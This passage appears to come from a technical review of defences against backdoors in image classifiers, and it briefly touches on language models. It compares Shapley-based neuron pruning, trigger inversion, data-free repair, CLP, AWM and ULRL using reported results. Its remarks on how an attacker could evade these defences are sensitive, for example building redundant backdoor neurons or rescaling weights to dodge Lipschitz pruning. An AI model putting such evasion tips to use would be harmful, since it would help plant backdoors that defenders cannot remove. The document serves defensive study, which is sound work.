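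On a smaller network with 2,976 filters, the bandit method needed 8.7% as many samples as plain sampling and gave nearly the same ranking. Computing the estimates for Inception-v3 still took 21 hours on 100 machines. Researchers still use this approach. For example, *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning* (2026) applies it to networks that learn one task after another.

### Two shortcuts for finding backdoor neurons

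In the few-shot paper, Guan and colleagues change both parts of this method. They also stop an order early, once ASR falls below a threshold such as 0.2, but they record nothing for the remaining neurons in that order, whereas Ghorbani and Zou would record a zero for each.

The difference matters when there are few orders. Suppose removing neuron X from a nearly intact network lowers ASR by 0.6, and removing neuron Y lowers it by 0.2. In 50 orders, X comes up before the cutoff once and Y four times. If missing records count as zero, X averages 0.6/50 = 0.012 and Y averages 0.8/50 = 0.016, so the less important neuron ranks higher. If missing records don't count, the averages are 0.6 and 0.2, but the estimate for X then depends on a single measurement.

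Such thin evidence would be common with purely random orders. If each of 50 orders stops after 100 of 4,000 neurons, a neuron gets 1.25 records on average, and about 28% of neurons get none. Guan and colleagues therefore choose later orders with an ε-greedy rule, which mostly picks options that look good but sometimes tries others:

1. Use random orders at first.
2. Split the neurons into a leading group, with the highest estimates so far, and the rest.
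3. Fill each place in the next order with a random neuron from the leading group with probability 1 − ε, or with one from the rest with probability ε.
4. Update the estimates after each order, and the leading group with them.

Suspected neurons now come early, so the method measures them often and before the cutoff. In their test, Guan and colleagues made the first 30 orders random, then set ε to 0.5 for the next ten and 0.3 for the last ten.

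They checked the result against a reference ranking made from 5,000 orders. Using 50 orders, their method picked a top 50 that included 46 of the reference's top 70 neurons. The bandit method's top 50 included 27, using the same number of orders. They say this is because its ranges narrow too slowly, and the formula that Ghorbani and Zou used supports this. With their settings, the range after 50 records extends at least 0.14 on either side of the estimate. The 50th-highest value in a network can't be much above 0.02 if the values sum to at most 1 and few are negative. So at this stage the bandit method can rule out hardly any neurons, and the test mostly compares ε-greedy orders with random ones.

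The test also covers only one task, and the paper doesn't state whether the 5,000 reference orders stopped early too. If they did, the reference shares one of the method's shortcuts. Otherwise, the agreement is more impressive, because the reference includes heavily damaged networks that the faster method never measures.

### What the shortcuts change

The Shapley value gives every stage of the removal equal weight, so with 4,000 neurons, stopping after the first 100 removals discards 97.5% of the weight. The ε-greedy rule also makes some removal orders much more likely than others. As a result, the scores are biased estimates of the Shapley value and no longer sum to the network's ASR. They rank neurons by how much each matters when the network is nearly intact and other suspected neurons have probably been removed.

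This ranking may be more useful to a defender, because someone who plans to remove 1% of the neurons has little reason to care what a neuron does after 90% of the others are gone. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Shapley Value-based Non-Uniform Pruning of Large Language Models*, make the same choice deliberately. They estimate the value of each of a language model's 32 layers by switching off only that layer and its neighbors, within a window of five. This requires testing 512 subsets instead of 4.3 billion. They argue that testing a model with only a few scattered layers left is a poor way to learn what any layer contributes.

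But ranking neurons while the network is nearly intact partly brings back the problem with removing one neuron at a time. Suppose that A and B can each carry the backdoor in a network of 4,000 neurons, and that the network breaks down after 100 removals in any order. Removing A lowers ASR only if B has already been removed. With random orders, this happens in about 1.2% of A's records, so A's expected score is 0.012 instead of 0.5. The chance that at least one of 50 random orders removes both neurons before the network breaks down is about 3%. If no drop is recorded for either neuron, the ε-greedy rule has no basis for moving them forward, and the method would probably miss them.

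The repairs Guan and colleagues report suggest that backdoors in practice rarely have such perfect backups, though an attacker who expected this defense might try to build one. Scoring neurons by the model's confidence in the target label could also help, since losing A might lower that confidence even if B keeps the label unchanged.

### Two lists, and absolute values

A high score for ASR isn't enough reason to prune a neuron. If the network needs a neuron to recognize anything at all, removing that neuron lowers accuracy and may also lower ASR, because the network may no longer recognize the trigger. To avoid this, Guan and colleagues rank the neurons by their effect on ASR and again by their effect on accuracy. They prune only neurons near the top of the ASR ranking and near the bottom of the accuracy ranking.

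Four invented neurons illustrate the rule:

| Neuron | Value for ASR | Value for accuracy | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.00 | Prune |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | Keep, because recognition depends on it |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.00 | Keep, because removing it gains nothing |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.25 | Keep |

The few-shot paper introduced the rule for defenders with no clean images, after pruning by ASR alone had lowered accuracy too much on images reconstructed from the model. The test-time paper uses the rule because some of the inputs a detector flags are clean.

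Ghorbani and Zou combined the two goals differently when they looked for filters that made a network vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool an ordinary model. Their score was the attack's success rate minus clean accuracy. Removing the 16 highest-ranked filters cut the attack's success from nearly 100% to 0.1%, but accuracy also fell, from 74% to 67%. Because Shapley values are additive, a neuron's value under this score is its value for attack success minus its value for clean accuracy. Neurons 1 and 2 in the table would then score 0.30 and 0.25, although pruning neuron 2 would do much more damage to clean accuracy. With two lists, accuracy is instead a condition that every pruned neuron has to meet.

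The test-time paper also changes how it measures a neuron's effect on accuracy. Removing a neuron can lower or raise accuracy, depending on which neurons have already been removed. If it lowers accuracy by six points in half of the removal orders and raises it by six points in the other half, the neuron's Shapley value is zero and it looks safe to prune. Guan and colleagues therefore average the absolute size of each change, which gives this neuron a value of six points. They call this the absolute Shapley value and use it only for the accuracy ranking. These values can sum to more than the network's total accuracy, so they no longer divide it among the neurons. They also keep random fluctuations that would otherwise cancel out, so the list of neurons to spare may include some that could safely be pruned, which is a safer mistake than leaving out neurons the network needs.

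The two-list rule can fail if the backdoor uses the same neurons as ordinary recognition, as in the attack on fine-pruning described earlier. Those neurons would rank high on both lists, so the rule would keep them. The defender could let more neurons onto the accuracy list, but would then have to accept a larger loss of accuracy or fine-tune afterwards.

### Faster estimators

The few-shot method took about ten minutes on one graphics card to estimate Shapley values from 50 orders on a traffic-sign network. That is acceptable for a one-time repair, but larger models could take much longer. Work from 2025 and 2026 offers several ways to reduce the number of measurements, though most were designed for other uses of Shapley values.

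Kolpaczki, Nielen and Hüllermeier (2025) observe in *Antithetic Sampling for Top-k Shapley Identification* that finding the k most important players doesn't require accurate values for all of them. Their method picks a random subset, then switches each player in turn on or off and records the change. One round takes n + 1 measurements for n players, about the same as a complete order, and the estimates remain unbiased. Because the method compares all players using nearly the same subset, luck in the choice of subset affects them similarly and tends to cancel. They also found that methods that estimate all values well don't always find the top k well, and vice versa. This supports judging an estimator for pruning by its top neurons, as Guan and colleagues did.

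This method would waste most of its computation if applied unchanged to a backdoored network of 4,000 neurons. It chooses the subset size uniformly between zero and all the neurons, so only about one round in 40 would test a network with 100 or fewer neurons missing. A defender could restrict it to nearly intact networks, but that would bias the estimate in the same way as early stopping does.

Other methods fit a simple model to a limited number of measurements and compute the values from that model. *ShaplEIG* (2026) describes these fitted models and random sampling as the two main approaches, and notes that sampling is generally unbiased. A fitted model can use each measurement for all neurons at once, but its values are only as accurate as its predictions. Adamczewski and colleagues fit a weighted linear regression that represents each measurement as a list of ones and zeros, showing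 which neurons were on or off. It did about as well as sampling in their 10-neuron layer, but they warn that it can be numerically unstable. *Pruning as a Cooperative Game* (2026) trains a small neural network to predict how well a language model works with some layers removed, then uses those predictions to estimate each layer's value. Such predictions would be harder to learn for a defender, who has to rank thousands of neurons rather than dozens of layers.

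High precision still requires many measurements. Even in *Adalina* (2026), a sampling method with a proven error bound, the expected squared error falls only in inverse proportion to the number of measurements.

The fastest method tested on backdoors adjusts the weights of selected neurons instead of pruning them. To select the neurons, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization*, use Deep SHAP, which approximates Shapley values by passing scores backward through the network once. They compute the scores for the backdoored model and for a clean version of the same model, then choose the neurons whose scores differ most. This took 4 to 12 seconds.

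Their ranking found relevant neurons. On a CIFAR-10 network with a BadNets backdoor, adjusting the top-ranked neurons cut ASR by 99%, while adjusting the same number of random neurons cut it by 0.5%. But their method requires much more than Guan and colleagues' does. It needs triggered inputs, and the repair used 1,000 test images. Most importantly, it needs the model from before the attack, which a defender could use instead of repairing the backdoored one.

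All these rankings also depend on fairly few neurons carrying the backdoor. That was true of the image classifiers Guan and colleagues tested but may not be true of language models. In *ToxScreen* (2026), pruning failed to isolate a backdoor related to sentiment, which persisted and sometimes grew stronger as the rest of the model degraded. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) reports that the effects of single neurons cancel out in models that reason step by step, so its measurements couldn't locate importance in groups smaller than about 100 neurons. A defender could treat groups of about that size as the players in the Shapley estimate, which would also reduce the computation needed, but pruning a whole group risks removing many neurons the model needs.

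## Repairing a model with one clean image per class, or none

Ranking neurons by their effect on ASR requires triggered images, and someone who has just downloaded a suspect model usually has none. In the few-shot paper, Guan and colleagues make substitutes from one clean image per class. Their full repair, Shapley Pruning, has six steps:

1. For each class, search for a small change that makes the model assign every image to that class.
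2. Compare the sizes of these changes. If one is abnormally small, take its class as the target label.
3. Add that change to the clean images.
4. Estimate each neuron's Shapley value for ASR on the altered images.
5. Prune neurons from the top of the ranking, about 1% of the network.
6. Fine-tune the pruned network on the clean images.

Steps 1 and 2, which perform trigger inversion, come from Neural Cleanse with one modification. The later steps depend on them because the ranking shows which neurons respond to the inverted trigger, whether or not that trigger resembles the attacker's.

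### Searching for a stand-in trigger

An inverted trigger consists of a pattern T, which gives a color for every pixel, and a mask M, which gives a number between 0 and 1 for how strongly the pattern replaces the picture there. Adding it to a clean image a produces

a′ = (1 − M) ⊙ a + M ⊙ T

where ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. A mask value of 1 replaces the pixel, 0 leaves it alone, and 0.1 mixes in a tenth of the pattern. For each class c, the search looks for the M and T that minimize

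CE(c, f(a′)) + λ · |M|₁

over the clean images. CE is the cross-entropy loss, which is low when the model f gives class c a high probability. |M|₁ is the L1 norm of the mask, the sum of its values, so a solid patch of 5 by 5 pixels has a norm of 25. Without this penalty, the search could turn any picture into an airplane by painting an airplane over it. The penalty favors cheaper changes, and a backdoor is a very cheap way to reach the target label.

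The weight λ balances the two terms. In Neural Cleanse, Wang and colleagues adjusted it during the search so that over 99% of the clean images still received label c, which means all of them when there are ten.

The recovered trigger doesn't have to match the attacker's exactly. On a traffic-sign network, Wang and colleagues recovered a white square with a norm of 14.71, close to the original's 16, and in the same place. The match was worse on a face recognition network backdoored by the Trojan attack, in which the attacker designs the trigger to excite chosen neurons. The original trigger had a norm of 3,481, but they recovered one with a norm of 311 in a different part of the picture. With one image per class, Guan and colleagues recovered triggers in roughly the right place but with different shapes and colors, which they attribute to the lack of data.

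The defender has to repeat the search for every class. For a network that recognizes 1,283 people, this took Wang and colleagues 14.6 seconds per class, or 5.2 hours in total. They cut the total to 1.3 hours by stopping every search early, then finishing only the 100 most promising, plus 100 random ones for comparison.

### Deciding which trigger is abnormally small

Both methods compare the norms using the median absolute deviation (MAD), a measure of spread that a few extreme values can't easily distort. The defender takes the median of the norms, computes each norm's distance from it, and takes the median of those distances. For normally distributed numbers, 1.4826 × MAD estimates the standard deviation, which gives each class an anomaly index:

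index = distance from the median / (1.4826 × MAD)

Neural Cleanse flags a class if its norm is below the median and its index is above 2. In the main tests, all six backdoored models had an index above 3, and their clean counterparts had an index below 2.

Guan and colleagues found that the search sometimes fails to reach a small mask, which leaves some harmless classes with very large norms and causes false alarms. Suppose a ten-class model has these norms, with 12 belonging to the target label:

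12, 50, 54, 58, 60, 64, 140, 160, 190, 240

The median is 62 and the MAD is 31, so the estimated standard deviation is about 46. The target label's index is 50/46, or 1.1, which is too low for the test to flag. The three largest norms all have an index above 2, so a test that flagged outliers in both directions would wrongly flag three harmless classes.

Shapley Pruning therefore uses only the norms below the median. Their distances from the median are 50, 12, 8, 4 and 2. The median of these distances is 8, so the estimated standard deviation is about 12 and the target label's index is 4.2. Guan and colleagues justify this by noting that a normal distribution is symmetric, so half of it is enough to estimate its spread. They are also looking only for an unusually small trigger, so they don't need the upper half.

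The disadvantage is that the estimate uses half as many numbers, only five on CIFAR-10. If a clean ten-class model had normally distributed norms, the smallest would have an index above 2 by chance roughly 30% of the time. The few-shot paper doesn't report how often its version of the test is right. A false alarm may not do much harm, though. When Wang and colleagues used fine-tuning rather than pruning to repair classes they had flagged by mistake, accuracy fell by less than 1%.

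### From the trigger to a repaired model

Because the Shapley ranking covers the whole network, the defender doesn't have to guess which layer contains the backdoor. Neural Cleanse can also repair a model by pruning, but it prunes one layer at a time, and the result depends on the layer. In the face network, pruning the second-to-last layer lowered accuracy from 97.55% to 81.4%, while pruning the last convolutional layer brought ASR below 1% and lowered accuracy by less than 0.8%. The best layer to prune may differ between networks. When Sun and colleagues compared a backdoored VGG16 with its clean counterpart, the last two fully connected layers differed most.

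Guan and colleagues tested the repair mainly on a network based on VGG11. For BadNets, they enlarged the images to 96 by 96 pixels, used a randomly colored square covering up to about 1% of the image, and poisoned 1% of the training set. Each cell in the table lists clean accuracy, then ASR. Every defense had one clean image per class, or 10 images each for CIFAR-10 and MNIST and 43 for GTSRB.

| Attack and dataset | Before | Fine-pruning | Neural Cleanse | Shapley Pruning |
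|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, CIFAR-10 | 86.05% / 99.57% | 35.39% / 10.19% | 78.98% / 46.32% | 85.63% / 0.06% |
| BadNets, GTSRB | 97.03% / 99.60% | 96.26% / 6.16% | 96.69% / 4.76% | 96.94% / 0.49% |
| Input-Aware, MNIST | 99.41% / 99.37% | 98.12% / 2.66% | 99.32% / 43.55% | 99.29% / 0.15% |
| Trojan, GTSRB | 97.08% / 92.06% | 16.32% / 2.56% | 95.01% / 2.01% | 96.03% / 0.98% |
| WaNet, GTSRB | 98.21% / 98.10% | 37.90% / 10.82% | 97.92% / 97.11% | 97.54% / 0.93% |

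Shapley Pruning brought ASR below 1% in all ten of the paper's tests. Accuracy fell by less than one point in seven of them, and the largest loss was 2.9 points, for a ResNet-18 on GTSRB. The fine-pruning result for CIFAR-10 may be a copying error, because the same two numbers appear for fine-pruning on CIFAR-100. But fine-pruning also ruined accuracy in several other tests, so the general finding doesn't depend on that row.

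Guan and colleagues repeated the repairs with the attacker's real trigger in place of the inverted one. ASR changed by at most 0.61 points, so imperfect inversion did little harm in these tests. Using up to 300 images per class on CIFAR-10 also made relatively little difference. More seriously, the paper doesn't compare Shapley Pruning with ANP, which removed BadNets with 50 images in Wu and Wang's experiments.

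On GTSRB, inversion took about 11 minutes and the Shapley estimates took another ten, while Neural Cleanse took about 12 minutes in total. Inversion takes longer as the number of classes grows, so it would probably take up most of the total time on a network with over a thousand classes.

### Reconstructing images when there are none

A defender with no clean images can make some from the model. Many networks contain batch normalization layers, which store the average and variance of each channel's activations during training. Yin, Molchanov and colleagues (2019), in *Dreaming to Distill*, use these statistics as a summary of the training data. They start with random noise, choose a label, and adjust the pixels until the network assigns that label and the activations match the stored averages and variances.

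Guan and colleagues use the same idea and minimize

α · CE(f(x), y) + β · L_bn(x) + γ · L_pr(x)

Here x is a reconstructed image, y is its chosen label, and α, β and γ are weights. L_bn measures how far the activations' averages and variances are from the stored ones, summed over the layers. L_pr penalizes abrupt changes between neighboring pixels and extreme pixel values, which makes the image look more like a photograph.

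The stored statistics make a large difference. Yin and colleagues trained new networks entirely on reconstructed CIFAR-10 images and tested them on real ones. A ResNet-18 trained on images from a ResNet-34 with 95.42% accuracy reached 91.43%, but only 29.98% when the images were reconstructed without the batch normalization term.

The rest of the repair is the same as before, except that the two-list rule spares neurons that matter for ordinary recognition, which limits the loss of accuracy. The table again lists clean accuracy, then ASR.

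| Attack and dataset | Before | Neural Cleanse on the same images | Shapley Pruning, no clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, CIFAR-10 | 86.51% / 100% | 82.48% / 56.71% | 83.04% / 0.90% |
| BadNets, CIFAR-100 | 62.08% / 99.98% | 47.12% / 27.82% | 59.51% / 0.89% |
| Trojan, GTSRB | 97.08% / 92.06% | 95.17% / 2.82% | 96.21% / 0.14% |

Without data, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by 3.5 points, compared with 0.4 when the defender had ten real images, although the two tests used different networks. The Trojan results before repair are the same as in the earlier table, and in that test the version without data did slightly better than the one with 43 real images. This may be because of the two-list rule, or because the defender can reconstruct more than one image per class.

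Batch normalization layers record their statistics while training on the poisoned set, as *Backdoor Mitigation by Correcting the Distribution of Neural Activations* (2023) notes, so poisoning can affect those statistics. Guan and colleagues assume it doesn't, because it alters so few training images. Suppose a backdoor neuron outputs 0 on clean images and 5 on triggered ones, and 1% of the training images carry the trigger. Its average is 0.05, still close to zero, but its variance is about 0.25 instead of zero. To match that variance, some reconstructed images would have to activate the neuron, so they might contain traces of the trigger. The effect would be stronger at higher poisoning rates, and none of the three tests measures it. Like ANP, the approach works only on networks with batch normalization.

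### The 2024 re-test

Guan and colleagues' original tests included patches, a pair of glasses, per-image triggers and a warp, but no faint overlays across the whole image. Jiyang Guan and Ran He, two of the four researchers, later tested such overlays with a third colleague. In the appendix to their paper on repair from live inputs, they ran Shapley Pruning on CIFAR-10 with a PreAct-ResNet18, a variant of the usual 18-layer network. The table adds fine-pruning results for the same backdoored models from the main paper. Each of the last three columns lists clean accuracy, then ASR.

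| Attack | Training poisoning rate | Before | Shapley Pruning | Fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 1% | 91.23% / 90.22% | 88.94% / 2.44% | 91.58% / 51.52% |
| Blended | 1% | 93.76% / 94.88% | 91.37% / 95.52% | 93.48% / 94.14% |
| SIG | 1% | 91.45% / 91.47% | 89.75% / 96.66% | 92.17% / 94.57% |
| LF | 1% | 93.76% / 86.74% | 91.12% / 89.36% | 93.30% / 87.37% |
| WaNet | 10% | 91.48% / 89.91% | 90.80% / 1.70% | 91.55% / 0.20% |

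Shapley Pruning removed the BadNets and WaNet backdoors but not those from Blended, SIG or LF. For those three, the attack success rate rose slightly and accuracy fell by about two points.

The re-test appears in a paper that proposes a replacement for Shapley Pruning, so the team had a reason to show the older method's weaknesses, but they also knew how to run it properly. The appendix doesn't state how many clean images the method received. Independent evidence would help, but the largest benchmark of such repairs, *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2024), doesn't include Shapley Pruning. It covers 16 other methods in 122,236 experiments.

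### Why inversion can miss an image-wide trigger

Guan and colleagues attribute the failures to inaccurate trigger inversion. The mask and pattern can represent a Blended trigger: if the overlay has a strength of 0.2, every mask value is 0.2 and T is the overlay. The problem is the penalty on the mask's norm, which is about 205 for this trigger on a 32 by 32 image, compared with 9 for a patch of 3 by 3 pixels. Wang and colleagues tried increasingly large white squares on GTSRB, whose images they also scaled to 32 by 32. Once the square exceeded 14 by 14 pixels, a norm of 196, the target label's norm no longer stood out from the others and the test stopped working.

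The penalty also pushes the search toward triggers that incur less of it, and these may not use the backdoor at all. *Pick your Poison* (2023) shows an inverted trigger for CIFAR-10 that looks like an airplane, so the model predicts "airplane". If Shapley Pruning used such a trigger, it would rank the neurons that respond to real airplanes. Pruning them would lower accuracy and leave the backdoor in place, which matches the re-test results.

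Some evidence suggests that the problem is the inversion, not the ranking. The team's newer method, which ranks neurons using triggered inputs caught by a detector, brought ASR below 3% for Blended, SIG and LF on the same backdoored networks. It differs from Shapley Pruning in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the inversion.

### The puzzle of WaNet

Shapley Pruning cut WaNet's ASR to 1.70% in the re-test and 0.93% in the original paper, even though inversion should fail on WaNet if it fails on other image-wide triggers. A warp should be even harder to invert than an overlay, because each pixel takes its new color from its neighbors, which no fixed mask and pattern can reproduce. Nguyen and Tran found that Neural Cleanse flagged none of their WaNet models, and that on MNIST and CIFAR-10 the anomaly index was lower than for a clean model.

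In *UNICORN*, Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023) ran Neural Cleanse's search with ten clean images per class on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, then added the inverted triggers to new images. The triggers produced the target label 90.75% of the time for Blended and 89.69% for SIG, but only 61.90% for WaNet. Oddly, inversion did best on two of the attacks that Shapley Pruning failed to remove. But these scores only measure how often an inverted trigger produces the target label, so a patch that looks like an airplane would also score well if airplane were the target.

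One explanation is that WaNet's backdoor is fragile, so almost any repair removes it. Fine-pruning, which involves no inversion, cut its ASR to 0.20% on the re-test's own model. In *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025), plain fine-tuning reduced WaNet's ASR to 0.99% on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, and fine-pruning reduced it to 4.60% but left Blended's at 99.99%. The final fine-tuning step of Shapley Pruning may therefore have caused much of the drop in WaNet's ASR. The re-test's WaNet model also had ten times as much poisoned training data as the others, which may have made its backdoor easier to remove.

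But WaNet isn't always easy to remove. In Guan and colleagues' tests, fine-pruning left its ASR at 72.07% on a VGG19 and 86.74% on CIFAR-100. In the original few-shot test on GTSRB, the ASR was still 97.11% after Neural Cleanse fine-tuned the network, so the Shapley-guided pruning probably did matter there. Guan and colleagues' explanation is that even per-image triggers rely on a few sensitive neurons. An inverted patch might activate those neurons without looking anything like a warp. If so, the repair depends on whether the inverted trigger activates the same neurons as the real one, and the real trigger's size is only a rough guide to that.

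Nobody seems to have tested this directly on the re-test's models. Doing so would require running Shapley Pruning on them with the real triggers, as in the original paper, and again without the final fine-tuning.

### A wider search

UNICORN, the method from the same paper, tries to fix the inversion step by also searching for a transformation φ under which the trigger becomes small:

a′ = φ⁻¹((1 − M) ⊙ φ(a) + M ⊙ T)

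For an ordinary patch, φ does nothing, so the formula is the same as before. For other triggers, φ might represent the picture in terms of frequencies or shapes, so that changing a small part of this representation affects every pixel. Two neural networks learn φ and its inverse during the search.

UNICORN also requires the inverted trigger to work through a small set of internal activations. It checks that the model still gives the target label when those activations come from a triggered image and the rest come from a different clean image. This makes the search less likely to return a picture of an airplane as the trigger. Removing the requirement lowered the average success rate of the inverted triggers on one network from 94.25% to 64.56%.

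In the comparison with Neural Cleanse, UNICORN's triggers worked on over 99% of images for Blended, SIG and WaNet. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research program on backdoors, calls UNICORN a robust solution. UNICORN would be a natural replacement for step 1 of Shapley Pruning, but the tests used ten images per class and didn't include pruning. Learning two extra networks from one image per class could be much harder.

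### Signs that the repair is failing

Several warning signs are visible without the attacker's trigger:

- No class has an abnormally small norm. The model may be clean, or its trigger may cover the whole image.
- Many classes have small norms. The attacker may have planted several backdoors. In Wang and colleagues' tests on GTSRB, the outlier test broke down once more than 8 of the 43 classes had their own trigger, although the search still recovered each one.
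- The inverted trigger looks like an object from the target class, or like a faint haze over the whole picture.
- The inverted trigger works on the images used to find it but not on others. With ten images, the search can easily overfit, so even a few spare images are useful here.
- ASR for the inverted trigger falls slowly during pruning, or accuracy falls with it. In the successful repairs, removing about 1% of the neurons was enough.
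- ASR rises again after fine-tuning. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) reports a different pruning method after which fine-tuning restored a BadNets backdoor on CIFAR-10 to 100%. The defender should measure ASR both before and after this step and keep a copy of the pruned model.
- A new search on the repaired model finds another small trigger for the same class. When Wang and colleagues planted nine triggers with one target label, a single round of Neural Cleanse removed only one of them. Three rounds brought all nine below 5%.

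The most dangerous failure shows none of these signs, because the repair appears to work while the backdoor remains. Wang and colleagues used their inverted trigger to prune 30% of the neurons in one layer of the face recognition network with the Trojan backdoor. The inverted trigger's success rate fell to 10.1%, but the attacker's real trigger still worked 87.3% of the time.

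## Other repairs of image models that need few or no clean samples

Shapley Pruning depends on a stand-in trigger, but other repairs get evidence of a backdoor from the weights alone, from a search that doesn't assume a target label, from the model's response to unlearning, or from its internal features.

### Pruning from the weights alone

Channel Lipschitz pruning (CLP) needs no images. Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022) reason in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness* that a small trigger must cause a large change somewhere in the network. A channel that detects a trigger should therefore have a high Lipschitz constant, which is the largest possible ratio between a change in a function's output and the change in its input.

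The weights give an upper bound on this constant. For channel k in layer l,

Lipschitz constant ≤ ‖wₖ‖ · σ(W₁) · σ(W₂) · … · σ(Wₗ₋₁)

where wₖ holds the channel's own weights and σ(W) is the most that a layer's weight matrix W can stretch any input. All channels in a layer share the σ terms, so comparing them requires only their own weights:

1. Merge each convolution with the batch normalization that follows it.
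2. Arrange each channel's weights as a matrix and compute its largest singular value, which measures how much the channel can amplify its input.
3. In each layer, compute the mean μ and standard deviation s of these values.
4. Prune every channel whose value exceeds μ + u·s.

Zheng and colleagues set u to 3 on CIFAR-10 and 5 on Tiny ImageNet. If a layer's values had a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.2, a u of 3 would put the threshold at 1.6.

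Across seven attacks on CIFAR-10, CLP cut the average ASR from 98.72% to 2.81% and lowered clean accuracy by 0.67 points. It took 2.87 seconds on an ordinary processor, while four other repairs took 12 to 26 seconds on a graphics card. With 500 clean images, NAD reduced the ASR to 4.30% and ANP reduced it to 18.23%. NAD and ANP have identical results for three of the seven attacks, which may be a copying error.

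CLP did much worse in a later test. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* reports that it left an average ASR of 29.33% and an accuracy of 75.73% on CIFAR-10. For WaNet, accuracy fell to 10.23% and ASR was 100%, so the pruned network apparently gave almost every image the target label.

The choice of u may explain part of the difference. Zheng and colleagues found that the best value for a VGG-16 was about 9, although they recommend 3 to 4 in general. A defender with no data can't choose u by measuring accuracy or ASR. But they could use any unlabeled pictures to detect a collapse like the one with WaNet, because the pruned network would give nearly all of them the same label.

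The threshold also fails if the backdoor occupies too many of a layer's channels. Suppose 10% of the channels share one high score and the rest share one low score. The high scores are then exactly three standard deviations above the mean, however large the gap, so CLP with u = 3 prunes nothing. An attacker who edits the weights could also divide one channel's output by ten and multiply the weights applied to it by ten. This would lower that channel's score tenfold without changing the network's output, although scores in the next layer might rise.

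### Searching for a harmful change to the image

Adversarial weight masking (AWM) works with one clean image per class. Chai and Chen (2022), in *One-shot Neural Backdoor Erasing via Adversarial Weight Masking*, developed it from ANP, which disturbs neurons and prunes those that make the network fragile. With only ten images, they found, ANP's disturbances no longer pushed predictions toward the target label. AWM disturbs the image instead, and scales down individual weights instead of removing whole neurons. It chooses masks m between 0 and 1, one for each weight, to minimize

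α · L(x; m·θ) + β · max L(x + Δ; m·θ) + γ · Σm

Here θ is the network's weights, L is the loss on the clean images x, and Δ is a single change added to every image. The maximum is over all Δ whose absolute values sum to at most τ. The α term preserves accuracy, the β term penalizes weights that let Δ cause errors, and the γ term pushes masks toward zero. All masks start at 1, and AWM then repeats two steps for 100 rounds:

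1. Reset Δ to zero, change it in ten steps that increase the loss, and shrink it if it exceeds the limit τ.
2. Adjust the masks in ten steps that reduce the whole formula.

This is a form of trigger inversion, but it needs one search per round instead of one per class, and it accepts any wrong label. The default size limit, τ = 1,000, would allow every color value in a CIFAR-10 image to change by almost a third of its full range, so an overlay on the whole image can fit within it.

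Each cell of the table lists clean accuracy, then ASR, for repairs using one clean image per class. Chai and Chen expect a successful repair to leave an ASR of about 10% on CIFAR-10, apparently because they include images of the target class when measuring ASR.

| Attack, dataset and network | Before | ANP | AWM |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 87.83% / 97.90% | 60.35% / 32.83% | 76.46% / 8.98% |
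| Trojan watermark, CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 88.00% / 99.96% | 50.42% / 35.50% | 74.28% / 8.66% |
| Noise over the whole image, CIFAR-10, ShuffleNet | 84.37% / 99.93% | 44.15% / 32.51% | 69.75% / 2.69% |
| WaNet, CIFAR-10, ShuffleNet | 89.85% / 99.22% | 64.39% / 4.77% | 76.35% / 7.49% |
| BadNets, GTSRB, ResNet-18 | 98.58% / 98.98% | 96.79% / 2.96% | 96.91% / 3.67% |

In these tests, AWM removed the backdoors, including the one with an image-wide trigger, but lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy by 11 to 15 points. Many users would not accept such losses, though Chai and Chen call them minimal. With 500 images, the loss on a ResNet-18 was two to four points.

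Results from ten images also vary a lot. Without the γ term, accuracy after the BadNets repair is 80.38% in one of the paper's tables and 66.32% in another, though the setup appears to be the same.

Because AWM searches for a new Δ in every round, it can find another trigger after weakening the first. When Chai and Chen planted three triggers in one network, AWM with ten clean images cut each trigger's ASR from over 95% to between 10% and 16%, but accuracy fell from 84.86% to 71.83%.

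### Unlearning clean images to expose the target label

Min, Pham and Sun (2024), in *Unified Neural Backdoor Removal with Only Few Clean Samples*, present ULRL, short for "unlearn and relearn". Like reconstructive neuron pruning, it first trains the model to fail on clean images. It then looks for unusual changes in the last layer, which has one neuron per class:

1. Train the model to increase its loss on the clean images until its accuracy on them falls below 20%.
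2. Measure how much each output neuron's weights changed, and flag neurons whose score, based on the median, is above 3.5.
3. Restore the original weights, then replace those of the flagged neurons with small random numbers.
4. Fine-tune the whole network on the clean images, while pushing the flagged neurons away from their old weights.

The fine-tuning minimizes

classification loss + α · Σ cos(wᵢ, wᵢ′)

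where wᵢ and wᵢ′ are a flagged neuron's new and old weights. The cosine is 1 if they point in the same direction and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

Min and colleagues argue that a model can easily be made to fail on clean images by strengthening its backdoor, so the target label's neuron should change unusually. In a CIFAR-10 network with a Blended backdoor, the target "airplane" scored 23.20. The harmless class "frog" scored 12.43, so ULRL reset its neuron too. After eight passes through 500 clean images, ASR had fallen from 99.92% to 0.49% and accuracy from 93.47% to 90.43%.

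ULRL's advantage over ANP depends on the network. With 1% of the training data, Min and colleagues measured these averages over all the attacks they ran in each setting:

| Dataset and network | ULRL: change in accuracy | ULRL: ASR | ANP: change in accuracy | ANP: ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PreAct-ResNet18 | +0.66 points | 1.23% | −4.87 points | 13.96% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG19 | −1.89 points | 12.66% | −3.87 points | 11.36% |
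| GTSRB, VGG19 | −1.46 points | 10.63% | −0.53 points | 5.50% |

Some of the reported accuracy gains come from models that the attack had ruined. On Tiny ImageNet with the PreAct-ResNet18, one attack left a model with 2.04% accuracy, and ULRL raised it by 54.53 points. Accuracy rose by an average of 4.57 points over nine attacks, but the other eight models lost 1.7 points on average.

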